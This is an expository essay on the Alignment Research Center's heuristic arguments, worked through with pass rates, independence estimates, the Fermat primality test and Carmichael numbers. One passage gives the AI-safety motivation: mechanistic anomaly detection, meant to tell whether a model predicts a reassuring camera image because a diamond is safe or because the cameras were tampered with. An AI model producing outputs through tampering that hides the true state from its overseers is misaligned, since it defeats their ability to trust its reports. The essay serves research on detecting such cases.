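# Heuristic explanations of how often a function returns 1, when the explaining property cannot be tested

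## Three ways to support a claim about how often a function returns 1

A heuristic argument is a chain of deductive reasoning that ends in a best estimate instead of a proof, and that can be revised if someone points out structure it missed. Number theorists have long used such arguments to guess how common various kinds of primes are. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to turn them into a general tool for explaining the behavior of computations, including neural networks. One puzzle in that project concerns functions that return 1 more often than chance suggests, where the only known reason is that many inputs have a property that forces the output to be 1. No fast procedure can tell which inputs have this property. The property explains how often the function returns 1, but it is much less clear whether it explains the output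 on any particular input.

Let f be a function that takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. It could be a few lines of code, a logic circuit, or a neural network with a yes-or-no check on its output. The pass rate of f is the probability that it returns 1 when the n bits are chosen by flipping n fair coins. (Inputs can also come from another distribution, and the pass rate then depends on which one.) Suppose someone claims that the pass rate is at least a tenth. A computer can check this when n is 20 by trying all of the roughly one million inputs. But when n is 300 there are about 10^90 inputs, which is too many to try, so the claim needs another kind of support.

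### Sampling

The simplest method is to run f on 10,000 random inputs and count how many return 1. If 1,100 do, the estimate is 11%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, and a true rate below 10% would be very surprising. The error is proportional to one over the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many runs, and one more decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. The error doesn't depend on the length of the input, so a function of a million bits needs no more samples than a function of thirty. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), about 10,000 samples are enough to tell a pass rate of 0.49 from one of 0.5.

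Rare events are harder to estimate by sampling. ARC considers a check that returns 1 only when three separate conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the check returns 1 about once in 10^18 inputs, and confirming that by sampling would take roughly 10^18 runs. Someone who knew the check had this structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

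Sampling also doesn't explain the rate it measures. If f returns 1 on 11% of ten thousand sampled inputs, we can infer that something about f causes this, but not what. The inference depends almost entirely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones, which is a very good assumption for random draws. ARC illustrates this dependence with an extreme case, in which an estimator works only from the structure of f. Suppose a crude analysis of the structure suggests an average output of 0, and the estimator then runs f on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the rate near 100%, but the structural estimate should be 100/2^n, because those hundred inputs certainly return 1 and nothing in the structure found so far extends the pattern to any others.

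For neural networks, sampling is usually the only method available. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, observes that anyone can generate random mathematics problems and measure how often GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's language models, solves them, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. A measured rate holds only for the distribution the samples came from, so a different kind of problem requires new measurements. Someone who knew why the model succeeds might be able to predict where it would start to fail.

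### Proof

A proof would remove the doubt. In principle, we can always prove a true claim of this kind by running f on every input and recording the results. Any shorter proof has to use structure in f.

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others wrote several proofs of lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that they had trained on a simple algorithmic task. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the brute-force proof gave the tightest bound but was very long, while the trivial proof showed only that the network is right at least 0% of the time. Between these extremes, proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, which fits the common view among mathematicians that shorter proofs carry more insight. But the best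 available bound got looser as the proofs got shorter.

ARC concludes that provable guarantees will not work for large networks, extrapolating from small models. A proof has to allow for every way in which the parts of a network could interact, including interactions unrelated to the behavior being explained, and assume the worst about each. The underlying difficulty is familiar in mathematics, where it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For example, almost everyone expects a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, since nobody knows of any reason for 0 to appear more or less often than the other digits, but nobody has proved it. Similarly, all the evidence may suggest that f returns 1 on a tenth of its inputs even though nobody knows how to prove it.

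### The presumption of independence

The argument about π follows a general rule for combining estimates, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes. If we have estimates for the probabilities of two events and know of no connection between the events, we presume they are independent and multiply the estimates. We drop the presumption as soon as someone notices a connection. The paper credits the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially this form.

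A small calculation shows both halves of the rule. Take three random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Let A be 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, let B be 1 when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and let f return 1 when A and B are both 1. Someone has worked out that A is 1 a quarter of the time and that B is 1 a quarter of the time, and has looked no further. The presumption of independence gives

P(A and B) ≈ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

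or 6.25%, so the claim that f passes on at least a tenth of inputs looks false. Then a colleague points out that A and B share the input x₂. Whenever A is 1, x₂ is already 1, and B only needs x₃ to be 1 as well, which happens half the time. The revised figure is

P(A and B) = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8,

or 12.5%, and the claim is true after all. Had B required x₂ to be 0 instead, the shared bit would have pushed the estimate the other way, all the way down to zero, because A and B could then never both be 1. Before anyone noticed the shared bit there was no ground for leaning in either direction.

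With three bits, the corrected argument leaves nothing out, so it is a proof. Usually there is no clear point at which the corrections are complete.

To justify multiplication as the default, Christiano and colleagues compare it with a rule that looks more cautious, which takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone can prove. Now let A and B be two bits with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything about them. For each of the four possible combinations of values, anyone can prove only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. The midpoint rule therefore assigns 1/2 to each combination, and the four probabilities add up to 2. Treating each bit as a fair coin and multiplying gives 1/4 to each combination, for a total of 1. Other assignments would also add up to 1, but they would favor some combinations over others without a reason.

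The standard example from number theory is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². That gives roughly one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are actually four. The argument estimates only an average, so a chance error like this is not a problem for it.

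A second, more serious kind of error comes from leaving out a relevant fact. The probability given by a heuristic argument accounts for random variation but not for this kind of error. For example, 2 and 3 are the only neighboring primes, because one of any two neighbors is even, yet the same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30%. One such correction is that if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. Nobody can rule out a further correction without a proof.

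Estimates for circuits can be revised in the same way, with each estimate reasonable given what has been noticed so far. ARC built a circuit with eight inputs, in which a top half and a bottom half feed a final OR gate, which returns 1 unless both of its inputs are 0. An OR gate returns 1 on two random inputs three quarters of the time, so the first estimate of the pass rate is 0.75. But the two halves share the same eight inputs, and the placement of the NOT gates makes their outputs slightly anticorrelated, which raises the estimate to 0.78125. The last revision comes from noticing that wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, so one of them always outputs 1 and the pass rate is 1.

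Sampling would have given the pass rate of that circuit within a few dozen runs and exposed the mistake about A and B within a few hundred. Where sampling takes little compute, it is a good check on a heuristic argument, although it only reveals that something is missing, and the shared input still has to be found by examining the circuit. Some questions can't be checked this way. One is whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits, gives an output of all zeros. If the output bits behave like independent coin flips, each of the 2^256 inputs has a 1 in 2^256 chance of working, and the probability that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Sampling can't realistically settle this question, and nobody expects a proof soon. Heuristic methods can also be useful where sampling is possible. ARC has described an algorithm that estimates the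 average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple layered neural network, directly from its weights. It needs less compute than sampling for the same accuracy, although that accuracy is an average over possible settings of the weights and need not hold for every individual network.

### Efficiency, and the difference between a rate and a single input

With unlimited time, anyone could find the exact pass rate of f by trying every input, or settle whether a number is prime by trying every possible divisor, so the interesting question is what a procedure can do in reasonable time. Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial, such as the square or cube, of the input's length in bits. A number around 10^300 is only about a thousand bits long, but looking for its divisors one by one could take about 10^150 divisions, which is too many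 to carry out. The Fermat test, which every prime passes, is efficient. It requires raising a random number to an enormous power, but repeated squaring does this with about a thousand squarings and at most as many further multiplications.

A trained neural network has a fixed size, so polynomial growth means little for it. In this setting, "efficient" means using about as much compute as running the network. ARC applies this standard to its own estimators, so an estimator meant to do as well as a thousand samples may take about as long as a thousand runs of the model.

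By either standard, a claim about a rate differs in kind from a fact about one input. If f is efficient, anyone can estimate its pass rate to within a percentage point by sampling, and a few faulty runs would barely change the estimate. A question about one input has no population to sample. About one in 700 of the numbers with a thousand binary digits is prime, and this would be true even if nobody could test them. Someone asked whether a particular one of those numbers is prime gets only starting odds from the rate. The rate can also be harder to find than the answer for one input, since running f once may take a moment, while the exact pass rate requires a count over all 2^n inputs.

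An explanation of a pass rate could therefore be entirely satisfactory without explaining why any particular input passes. ARC's plan for using explanations of neural networks treats the two as separate problems. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists three challenges: formalizing the notion of heuristic argument, finding such explanations for model behaviors, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior is "because of" a particular explanation. At the time, finding the explanations seemed to be the main technical risk, and Christiano had some intuition that checking single instances should be possible.

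### Where the question arose

Christiano returned to that check in December 2022, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, and was more doubtful. A mechanism here is the reason f returns 1 on a particular input, though the notion still has no agreed formal definition. ARC hoped that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can lead f to return 1, some efficient procedure can tell which of them was responsible on a given input. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates why ARC cared about this. A model that predicts camera images of a diamond in a vault may predict a reassuring picture because the diamond is safe or because someone has tampered with the cameras, and such a procedure could tell the two cases apart. Christiano thought the general claim was too striking to be probable. He also said that he had no example of a function that has two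 clearly distinct mechanisms but no known efficient way to tell them apart, and that he would love to see one.

In a reply to a reader beneath the post, he described what such an example might look like. The function would return 1 on more than a tenth of random inputs, and the reason would depend on an intermediate property that no efficient procedure can test. Any similarly simple argument would also have to rely on that property.

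## An argument that runs through a property no one can test

In Christiano's four-part description, x is a random input, φ (phi) is the intermediate property, and f is a function that is quick to run.

1. A heuristic argument shows that P(f(x) = 1) > 0.1.
2. The argument has two steps. A random input has φ with probability 0.1, and every input with φ makes f return 1.
3. No similarly simple argument leaves φ out. It is a "fundamental" part of the reason f returns 1 so often.
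4. There is no efficient way to test whether a given x has φ.

His example was the Fermat test, with "is prime" as φ. It fails only the last requirement, because fast and reliable tests for primes exist. That requirement is stricter than the one in the post, which was only that no efficient procedure be known.

### What goes wrong without each condition

If someone has only measured a pass rate of 11% by sampling, there is no argument for φ to be part of. Christiano and colleagues point out that sampling would give the same figure even if someone had deliberately scrambled the code of f beyond recognition. The argument should also improve on the default estimate. If f compares two 300-bit numbers and returns 1 when they agree, the pass rate under the presumption of independence is 1 in 2^300, so a rate of 10% needs an explanation. If f is an OR of two random bits, we don't need φ to explain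 why it often returns 1.

Both steps of the argument are necessary. "x contains an even number of 1s" is true of half of all inputs, but this is no help if it has no bearing on f. "Every bit of x is 1" might force f to return 1, but it covers a single input out of 2^n. Together, the two steps give

P(f = 1) ≥ P(φ) = 0.1.

The implication can be an ordinary theorem. In that case, only the estimate of how often φ holds is heuristic, and any error in the conclusion comes from that estimate.

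The requirement that φ be indispensable is the hardest to state precisely, and without it φ could be almost any collection of passing inputs, meaning inputs on which f returns 1. Christiano gives no example, but one is easy to make. Let f return 1 when the first two bits of x are both 1, which happens for 25% of inputs. Suppose some property h of the remaining bits holds for 40% of inputs and nobody can test it quickly, and let φ mean "the first two bits are 1 and h holds." Then φ holds for 10% of inputs (0.25 × 0.4), it forces f to return 1, and it has no efficient test. But h has nothing to do with why f returns 1. We could make any number of such examples, because sets of inputs vastly outnumber short programs, so nearly every large set of passing inputs lacks a fast test.

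ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* describes the same trick in general terms. Someone can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the proof of the implication never uses X. ARC hoped that such an argument would still cover inputs without X, since the proof works equally well for them. In the example above, the argument still works without h and gives a better estimate, 25% instead of 10%.

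Christiano's reply doesn't define "similarly simple" or "fundamental." It needs some limit on complexity, because an argument can always avoid φ by running f on all 2^n inputs and counting the 1s. But the reply doesn't specify how much longer than the original a rival argument may be, and ARC's rough ideas for measuring the quality of an argument don't settle this. It is also unclear what qualifies as avoiding φ. An argument might use a property that turns out to be φ under another description, and presumably that shouldn't qualify. ARC acknowledges a similar problem with the phrase "distinct mechanisms," since without a precise statement people may redraw the categories to avoid an awkward example.

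If φ does have an efficient test, anyone can check the explanation one input at a time. ARC's main example comes from the game of life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes in steps under simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one square right and one square down. Two sensors are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first about once in a million steps, but in ARC's imagined data this happens once in 10,000.

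The explanation is that gliders travel from one sensor to the other. ARC roughly estimates a probability of about 0.004% that a glider forms at a given cell, using a model that fills the grid at random and then applies the rules. If no debris gets in its way, a glider on the right diagonal sets off both sensors, 100 steps apart. The resulting estimate is below the observed rate but forty times the estimate that assumes independence. Someone can check whether a glider caused a particular pair of signals by looking at the simulated grid to see whether the five cells appeared and the path stayed clear. The explanation of the rate therefore also provides a test for single cases, which an untestable φ would prevent.

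In the same discussion, Ramana Kumar described the missing procedure as one that compares two passing inputs and determines whether the same mechanism produced both results. If having φ counts as one mechanism and passing without it as another, this is no easier than testing φ, because anyone with the procedure and one passing input that has φ could test any other passing input for φ by comparing the two.

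### Inputs that pass without the property

The four conditions imply that some inputs pass without having φ. If every passing input had φ, then f would return 1 exactly when x has φ, since φ forces f to return 1. Running f would then be an efficient test for φ, which the last condition rules out. Christiano's reply does not include this consequence or the calculations below, but they rely only on his conditions.

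There must also be a lot of these exceptions. If there were only a few, a procedure could run f, look x up in a list of the exceptions, and get the right answer every time. (This assumes that an efficient procedure may carry a different list for each input length.)

How much of the pass rate φ explains depends on the share of passing inputs that have it:

P(φ | f = 1) = P(φ) / P(f = 1).

The numerator is P(φ) because every input with φ passes. ARC uses the same kind of ratio in a simplified setting where N separate reasons can each produce an output, with probabilities p₁ to p_N. It calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if their probabilities add up to at least a fraction 1 − ε of the total, for some small ε.

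Two possible pass rates show how much the share matters. In both cases, φ holds for a tenth of inputs and someone uses f to test for φ.

| Pass rate of f | Share of passing inputs with φ | Random inputs on which f is wrong about φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1001 | 99.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 1 in 10 |

With a pass rate of 0.1001, f is a nearly perfect test for φ on random inputs. It accepts every input that has φ, and only one in 1,001 of the inputs it accepts lacks φ. But if inputs are 300 bits long, there are about 2 × 10^86 such exceptions, and someone who tries to find or build one may well succeed. Another fast procedure might catch that one, but by assumption every fast procedure fails on some inputs. Here φ is untestable only in this sense, which makes no practical difference unless someone chooses the inputs deliberately rather than at random.

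Complexity theorists have a standard definition for this. Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey *Average-Case Complexity* defines a heuristic algorithm with error probability at most δ as one that gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. (This sense of "heuristic" is unrelated to heuristic arguments.) f is such an algorithm for φ, with δ = 0.0001, when the inputs come from coin flips, but it is always wrong under a distribution that produces only exceptions. The survey also defines a heuristic scheme, which takes δ as a parameter, so the user can ask for a lower error by allowing a longer running time. Running f for longer does not lower its error, because f always gives the same answer on the same input.

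With a pass rate of 0.2, f fails on ordinary inputs too, since half of the inputs it accepts don't have φ. Its error rate over all random inputs is one in ten, the same as always answering that φ is absent. Running f is still informative, because a result of 0 rules out φ and a result of 1 raises the probability of φ from 10% to 50%.

The figure of 0.2 has a special significance. Suppose φ is so hard to test that no efficient procedure does better on random inputs than always answering "no," which is wrong a tenth of the time. Since f is efficient, it can't do better either. Its error rate is P(f = 1) − 0.1, so the pass rate must be at least 0.2, and φ covers at most half of the passing inputs. More generally, if every efficient procedure is wrong on at least a fraction δ of random inputs, then

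P(φ | f = 1) ≤ 0.1 / (0.1 + δ).

For example, when δ is 0.01, the share is at most 91%. If φ explains nearly the whole pass rate, f must be a good test for φ on random inputs. So if φ cannot be tested on random inputs, something else must explain a substantial part of the pass rate.

That remaining part makes it harder for φ to be indispensable. Suppose f passes on a fifth of inputs, and φ accounts for half of those passing inputs while a second property accounts for the other half. If the argument from the second property is about as simple as the one from φ, it shows equally well that f passes on at least a tenth of inputs, without using φ. Christiano and colleagues note that a claim of the form "A or B" often has two sufficient explanations, neither of them wrong. So for φ to be indispensable here, the other half must pass for a more complicated reason, or for no reason that any argument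 captures.

When the pass rate is 0.1001, any two properties that each hold for a tenth of inputs and force f to return 1 must overlap on at least 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1001 = 0.0999 of all inputs. On random inputs they would be almost the same property, although they could differ on rare inputs and one could be easier to test than the other.

For some large classes of problems, it is an open question whether a good test on random inputs can be turned into a good test on all inputs. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, study this question for the polynomial hierarchy, a family that includes every problem whose "yes" answers are quick to verify. If every problem in the family is easy on average, a 2021 theorem by Hirahara gives algorithms that work on all inputs, but with running times up to 2^O(n/log n), which is far from efficient. Goldberg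 and colleagues show that getting down to polynomial time is equivalent to a statement about estimating the length of the shortest fast program that produces a given string. They also show that this statement cannot be proved using only techniques that still work when every algorithm can consult the same outside source of answers.

Even a positive result wouldn't fix the problem with f. In this work, "easy on average" means that every problem in the family is easy under every distribution that an efficient process can sample from. The 0.1001 case guarantees only that one property is easy to test under one distribution.

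### Whether the argument supports the rate

The argument about the rate uses only how often φ holds and what φ implies. It doesn't require checking whether a particular x has φ, so the fact that nobody can do this doesn't obviously weaken it.

We can sometimes know how often a property holds even when we can't test for it. Cryptographers believe that some procedures for rearranging the n-bit strings are quick to run but infeasible to reverse, even in part. Suppose φ holds for x when the string that the procedure sends to x begins with three zeros. Exactly one string in eight begins with three zeros, and the procedure never sends two strings to the same place, so φ holds for exactly one x in eight. Someone given x still has no fast way to check whether φ holds.

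Unlike sampling, the argument also shows how we can change f while preserving the result. Christiano and colleagues observe that a proof does this for a circuit by showing which properties lead to its output. Here, if we rewrite f so that φ still forces a 1, the new function will return 1 on at least a tenth of inputs. We couldn't use a sample of the old function's outputs to predict the new one's unless we already knew what the two functions had in common.

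This kind of argument is open to doubt because a mistake in the estimate of P(φ) might be very hard to detect. If a property is testable, anyone can draw random inputs and count how many have it. If it isn't, they can sample f instead, but this gives only an upper limit on P(φ). If f returns 1 on 6% of a large sample, φ can't hold for 10% of inputs, since f would return 1 on all of those. If f returns 1 on 10%, P(φ) could be 0.1, but it could equally be 0.02, with f returning 1 on the other 8% of inputs for some unknown reason. A correct prediction of how often f returns 1 is some evidence for the argument, especially if the default estimate was near zero, but it doesn't establish that φ is as common as the argument claims.

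In some cases we can check the prediction in other ways. If a slow test for φ exists, we can apply it to every input of length 20, compare the count with the prediction, and repeat for a few more lengths. We then have to assume that the pattern continues at length 300, which is the kind of inference from tested to untested cases that a heuristic argument was supposed to replace. The scrambling example allows a better check. Anyone can pick a random string, note whether it begins with three zeros, and then scramble it to get a random x, already knowing whether x has φ. So we may be able to measure how often a property occurs by sampling, even if nobody can test for it on a given input. Christiano's conditions neither guarantee this nor rule it out.

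The argument seems to justify the rate, provided that the estimate of P(φ) is well supported. The lack of a test makes that estimate harder to check, but the same is true of the claim that some input to SHA-256 probably gives all zeros, and few people would reject that reasoning just because sampling can't confirm it. For a single passing input, the argument gives only the odds that φ holds, which are 1,000 to 1 in favor if the pass rate is 0.1001 and even if it is 0.2. These odds assume that the input came from coin flips and that nothing else is known about it.

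## Why the Fermat test passes as often as it does

In Christiano's example, f is the Fermat test and φ is the property of being prime. The test looks for evidence that a number is composite, meaning that it is a product of smaller numbers. To test n:

1. Pick a random whole number a smaller than n, called the base.
2. Compute the remainder of a^n on division by n.
3. If the remainder equals a, n passes. If not, n is certainly composite.

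An input is therefore a pair of numbers, n and a. The figure of 0.1 in Christiano's conditions is only illustrative. The Fermat test's pass rate is about 1/ln n, which is 0.1 when n is about 22,000 and lower for larger n.

### The calculation, and why primes pass

The Fermat test needs only the remainder of a^n on division by n, so we can reduce to a remainder after every multiplication and avoid writing out a^n, which would be impossible for large n. For n = 13 and a = 2, squaring 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which leaves remainder 3, and squaring 3 gives 9. These are the remainders of 2^2, 2^4 and 2^8. Since 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, the remainder of 2^13 is that of 9 × 3 × 2 = 54, which is 2, so 13 passes. For n = 15, the remainders of the same three powers are 4, 1 and 1. Since 15 = 8 + 4 + 2 + 1, the remainder of 2^15 is 1 × 1 × 4 × 2 = 8. This is not 2, so 15 is composite, although the calculation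 does not reveal its factors 3 and 5.

A prime p passes for every base. The proof goes from each base to the next, using the expansion

(a + 1)^p = a^p + (middle terms) + 1.

Each middle term has a coefficient of the form p!/(k!(p − k)!), with k between 1 and p − 1. The numerator contains the factor p, and because p is prime, the smaller factors in the denominator can't cancel it. So p divides every middle term, and (a + 1)^p leaves the same remainder as a^p + 1 when divided by p. Therefore, if a passes, so does a + 1. Since 1 passes, so does 2, then 3, and so on. For p = 5, the coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5. The proof fails for the composite number 4, where the coefficients are 4, 6 and 4, because 4 doesn't divide 6.

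About one in ln n of the numbers near n is prime, and every prime passes the Fermat test, so the pass rate is at least about 1/ln n. If dividing a^n by n left a random remainder between 0 and n − 1, the remainder would equal a only about once in n attempts, or once in roughly 10^300 attempts for a thousand-bit number. Fermat's little theorem proves that every prime passes, but we still need to explain how anyone knows the density of primes.

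### How common primes are

A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so n is prime if no prime up to √n divides it. A given prime p divides one number in p and misses the rest, a share of 1 − 1/p. If we presume that divisibility by different primes is independent, the probability that n is prime is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/3) × (1 − 1/5) × … , over all primes up to √n.

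Franz Mertens found in the nineteenth century that this product, over the primes up to a large number y, is close to 0.561/ln y. Here y is √n, whose logarithm is half that of n, so the estimate is about 1.12/ln n.

We can check this by hand near 10,000. The product of 1 − 1/p over the 25 primes below 100 is 0.120, which would mean 120 primes per thousand numbers. The estimate 1/ln(10,000) is 0.109, or 109 per thousand. There are 106 primes between 10,000 and 11,000.

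The correct rate of primes near n is 1/ln n. Legendre and Gauss conjectured this, and Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896 as the prime number theorem, which says that the number of primes up to x, divided by x/ln x, approaches 1 as x grows. Ekedahl's *Prime number heuristics* adds up 1/ln n over all n up to 10^8 and gets 5,762,209, against a true count of 5,761,455 primes. The product over primes up to √n is also nearly proportional to 1/ln n for large n, but it stays about 12% too high however large n becomes. For thousand-bit numbers it gives one prime in 617 instead of one in 693.

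For a few small primes, treating divisibility by each prime as independent is exactly right. Of any 30 consecutive numbers, exactly 8 are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, and 30 × 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 8. G. H. Hardy (1922) pointed out that if we remove the multiples of the first r primes from the numbers up to x, the same kind of product gives the number left to within about 2^r, or about 8 for three primes. But to find the primes up to 10,000 we must remove the multiples of 25 primes, and 2^25 is more than 33 million, so the bound is useless. Hardy extended the product to all primes up to √x anyway, got a false formula, and concluded that the extension was illegitimate.

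Independence fails among numbers just above 10,000 that have no prime factor below 23. Such a number has at most two prime factors, because 23 × 23 × 23 is already 12,167. If it has two, one must be above 100, since two primes below 100 multiply to less than 10,000. So none of these numbers is divisible by two different primes from 23 to 97. Under independence, some would be. Because the multiples of these primes don't overlap, they rule out more numbers than independence predicts, and fewer primes are left.

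The primes below 23 leave 17.1% of numbers. The primes from 23 to 97 would remove 29.6% of these under independence, but with no overlaps they remove 34.7%, the sum of 1/23, 1/29 and so on up to 1/97. This correction lowers the estimate from 120 primes per thousand to 112. For very large n, the same correction, with the cube root of n in place of 23, changes 1.12/ln n to about 1.001/ln n. The near-perfect agreement with 1/ln n is partly luck, because two smaller errors of about half a percent each cancel.

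George Pólya took a different approach to the discrepancy in *Heuristic Reasoning in the Theory of Numbers* (1959). He noted that extending the product to all primes up to n gives 0.561/ln n, which is too low. A number with no prime factor up to its square root is certainly prime, so the later factors shouldn't reduce the estimate at all. He then chose a limit in between, n raised to the power 0.561, because it gives exactly 1/ln n. He compared this to physicists adjusting a theory to fit the facts, and admitted that he didn't understand why this limit was the right one.

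With the same adjusted limit, Pólya's method also gives the formula for pairs of primes a fixed distance apart, which Hardy and Littlewood had reached by much deeper reasoning. That formula implies that pairs six apart should be twice as common as twin primes. Below 30 million there are 304,867 such pairs and 152,892 pairs of twins, a ratio of 1.994. The constant was chosen to fit one problem, so its success on others is some reason to trust it. This success doesn't explain what was wrong with the original argument, but the observation about overlaps does.

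The original heuristic argument contains no indication of the 12% error, but for the Fermat test the theorem shows that the pass rate is at least about 1/ln n without presuming independence. The multiplication is still instructive because it approximates the density of primes without testing any particular large number for primality.

### Composite numbers that pass

Some composite numbers also pass. For example, 15 passes with base 4 because 4^15 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 15. Testing a second random base usually shows that such a number is composite. The exceptions are Carmichael numbers, which are composite but pass for every base.

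Korselt's criterion, from 1899, is that a composite number n is a Carmichael number exactly when n is not divisible by the square of any prime and, for every prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1. Korselt gave no examples. Šimerka had found some in 1885 without explaining how, and Robert Carmichael, after whom they are named, published the smallest one, 561, in 1910.

The factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17. Subtracting 1 from each gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560:

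560 = 2 × 280 = 10 × 56 = 16 × 35.

561 passes for every a because 3, 11 and 17 all divide a^561 − a, and therefore so does their product, 561. If 11 does not divide a, then a^10 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 11, because 11 is prime. Then a^560, which is the 56th power of a^10, also leaves 1, so a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. If 11 does divide a, both remainders are 0. Either way, 11 divides a^561 − a. The same reasoning works for 3 and 17.

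The condition about repeated factors is necessary. ARC describes passing for every base as equivalent to p − 1 dividing n − 1 for each prime factor p of n, but this isn't enough. For example, 9 meets that condition, since 2 divides 8, yet it fails the test with base 3 because 3^9 leaves a remainder of 0 rather than 3 when divided by 9.

Carmichael numbers are very rare. The table compares their counts with the number of primes. The Carmichael counts up to 10^21 come from *The Carmichael Numbers up to 10^21* (Pinch, 2008), and the last one comes from *Algorithms for Carmichael Numbers* (Shallue and Webster), a paper for a conference in July 2026.

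| Numbers up to | Primes | Carmichael numbers | Primes for each Carmichael number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1,229 | 7 | 176 |
| 10^8 | 5,761,455 | 255 | 23,000 |
| 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^14 | 246,683 | 1.1 billion |
| 10^21 | 2.1 × 10^19 | 20,138,200 | 1 trillion |
| 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^22 | 308,279,939 | 60 trillion |

There are infinitely many Carmichael numbers. Alford, Granville and Pomerance proved this in *There are infinitely many Carmichael numbers* (1994) by looking for a number L such that p − 1 divides L for many primes p. If the product n of some of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by L, then L divides n − 1, so each p − 1 does too, and n is a Carmichael number. With L = 80, for example, the primes 3, 11 and 17 qualify, and their product, 561, is 7 × 80 + 1. The difficult part is showing that there are always values of L with enough suitable primes. Larsen and Wright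 proved in *Carmichael Numbers with a Specified Number of Prime Factors* (2025) that for every sufficiently large R, some Carmichael number has exactly R prime factors.

How fast the counts grow is less certain. Mathematicians have proved that, for large x, there are more than x^0.3389 Carmichael numbers up to x. The observed count at 10^24 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.354, but Pomerance argues heuristically that the exponent eventually approaches 1. Shallue and Webster remark that people who rely strictly on the data may find the proven lower bounds more convincing than this argument, and conjecture that the count will stay below the square root of x at least until x reaches 10^150. Even if Pomerance is right, a proven upper bound ensures that Carmichael numbers become an ever smaller fraction of the numbers that pass.

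Composites that are not Carmichael numbers can also pass, with an unlucky choice of base. Kim and Pomerance (1989), in *The probability that a random probable prime is composite*, bound both kinds of error together. They choose a random odd n up to x and a random base b, and accept n if b^(n − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. This version differs from Christiano's only when b and n share a factor. If x is 10^100, the probability that an accepted number is composite is below 2.77 × 10^−8. Primality therefore accounts for more than 99.99999% of passes, as measured by P(φ | f = 1), which makes the test excellent for random inputs.

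For smaller numbers, the provable upper limit on the probability that a passing number is composite is much higher than the true probability. In *Improved Error Bounds for the Fermat Primality Test on Random Inputs*, Lichtman and Pomerance lowered the limit at 10^60 from about 7% to 0.01%. They also computed the exact probability for numbers up to 2^36 (about 69 billion), which is 8.3 in a million. At 2^40 their proven limit is 43%, whereas random sampling suggests a true value of about 2 in a million.

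The sampling undercounted composite passes by between 1% and 36% at each of the seven sizes where Lichtman and Pomerance could check it against exact values. This may be because a small minority of composites account for most of the passing bases. *On the Number of False Witnesses for a Composite Number* (Erdős and Pomerance, 1986) shows that the number of bases a composite n passes is tiny compared with any fixed power of n for almost all composites, but the average is larger than n^(15/23). A sample that misses the exceptional composites will therefore tend to come out low.

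### Whether the argument can do without primality

Christiano thought that most passes are fundamentally "because of" primality, since he knew of no way to show that the test passes about 1/ln n of the time without first finding the density of primes. We can test this claim against an exact formula for the number of bases that n passes, in which the primality of n is never mentioned. Counting bases from 0 to n − 1, the number is the product, over the primes p that divide n, of

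1 + gcd(p − 1, n − 1),

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. The 1 counts bases that p divides, which always give matching remainders of 0. For the other bases, a^(n − 1) must leave a remainder of 1 on division by p. The p − 1 nonzero remainders are all powers of a single number, and exactly gcd(p − 1, n − 1) of them satisfy this. Choices for different primes combine freely, so we multiply. If a prime divides n more than once, its factor in the formula stays the same.

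For n = 15, the prime 3 contributes 1 + gcd(2, 14) = 3 and the prime 5 contributes 1 + gcd(4, 14) = 3, so 9 of the 15 bases pass. They are 0, 1, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 14. For n = 561, the primes 3, 11 and 17 contribute 1 + 2, 1 + 10 and 1 + 16, and the product is 3 × 11 × 17 = 561, so every base passes. If n is prime, its only prime factor is n itself, so the formula gives 1 + (n − 1) = n and every base passes.

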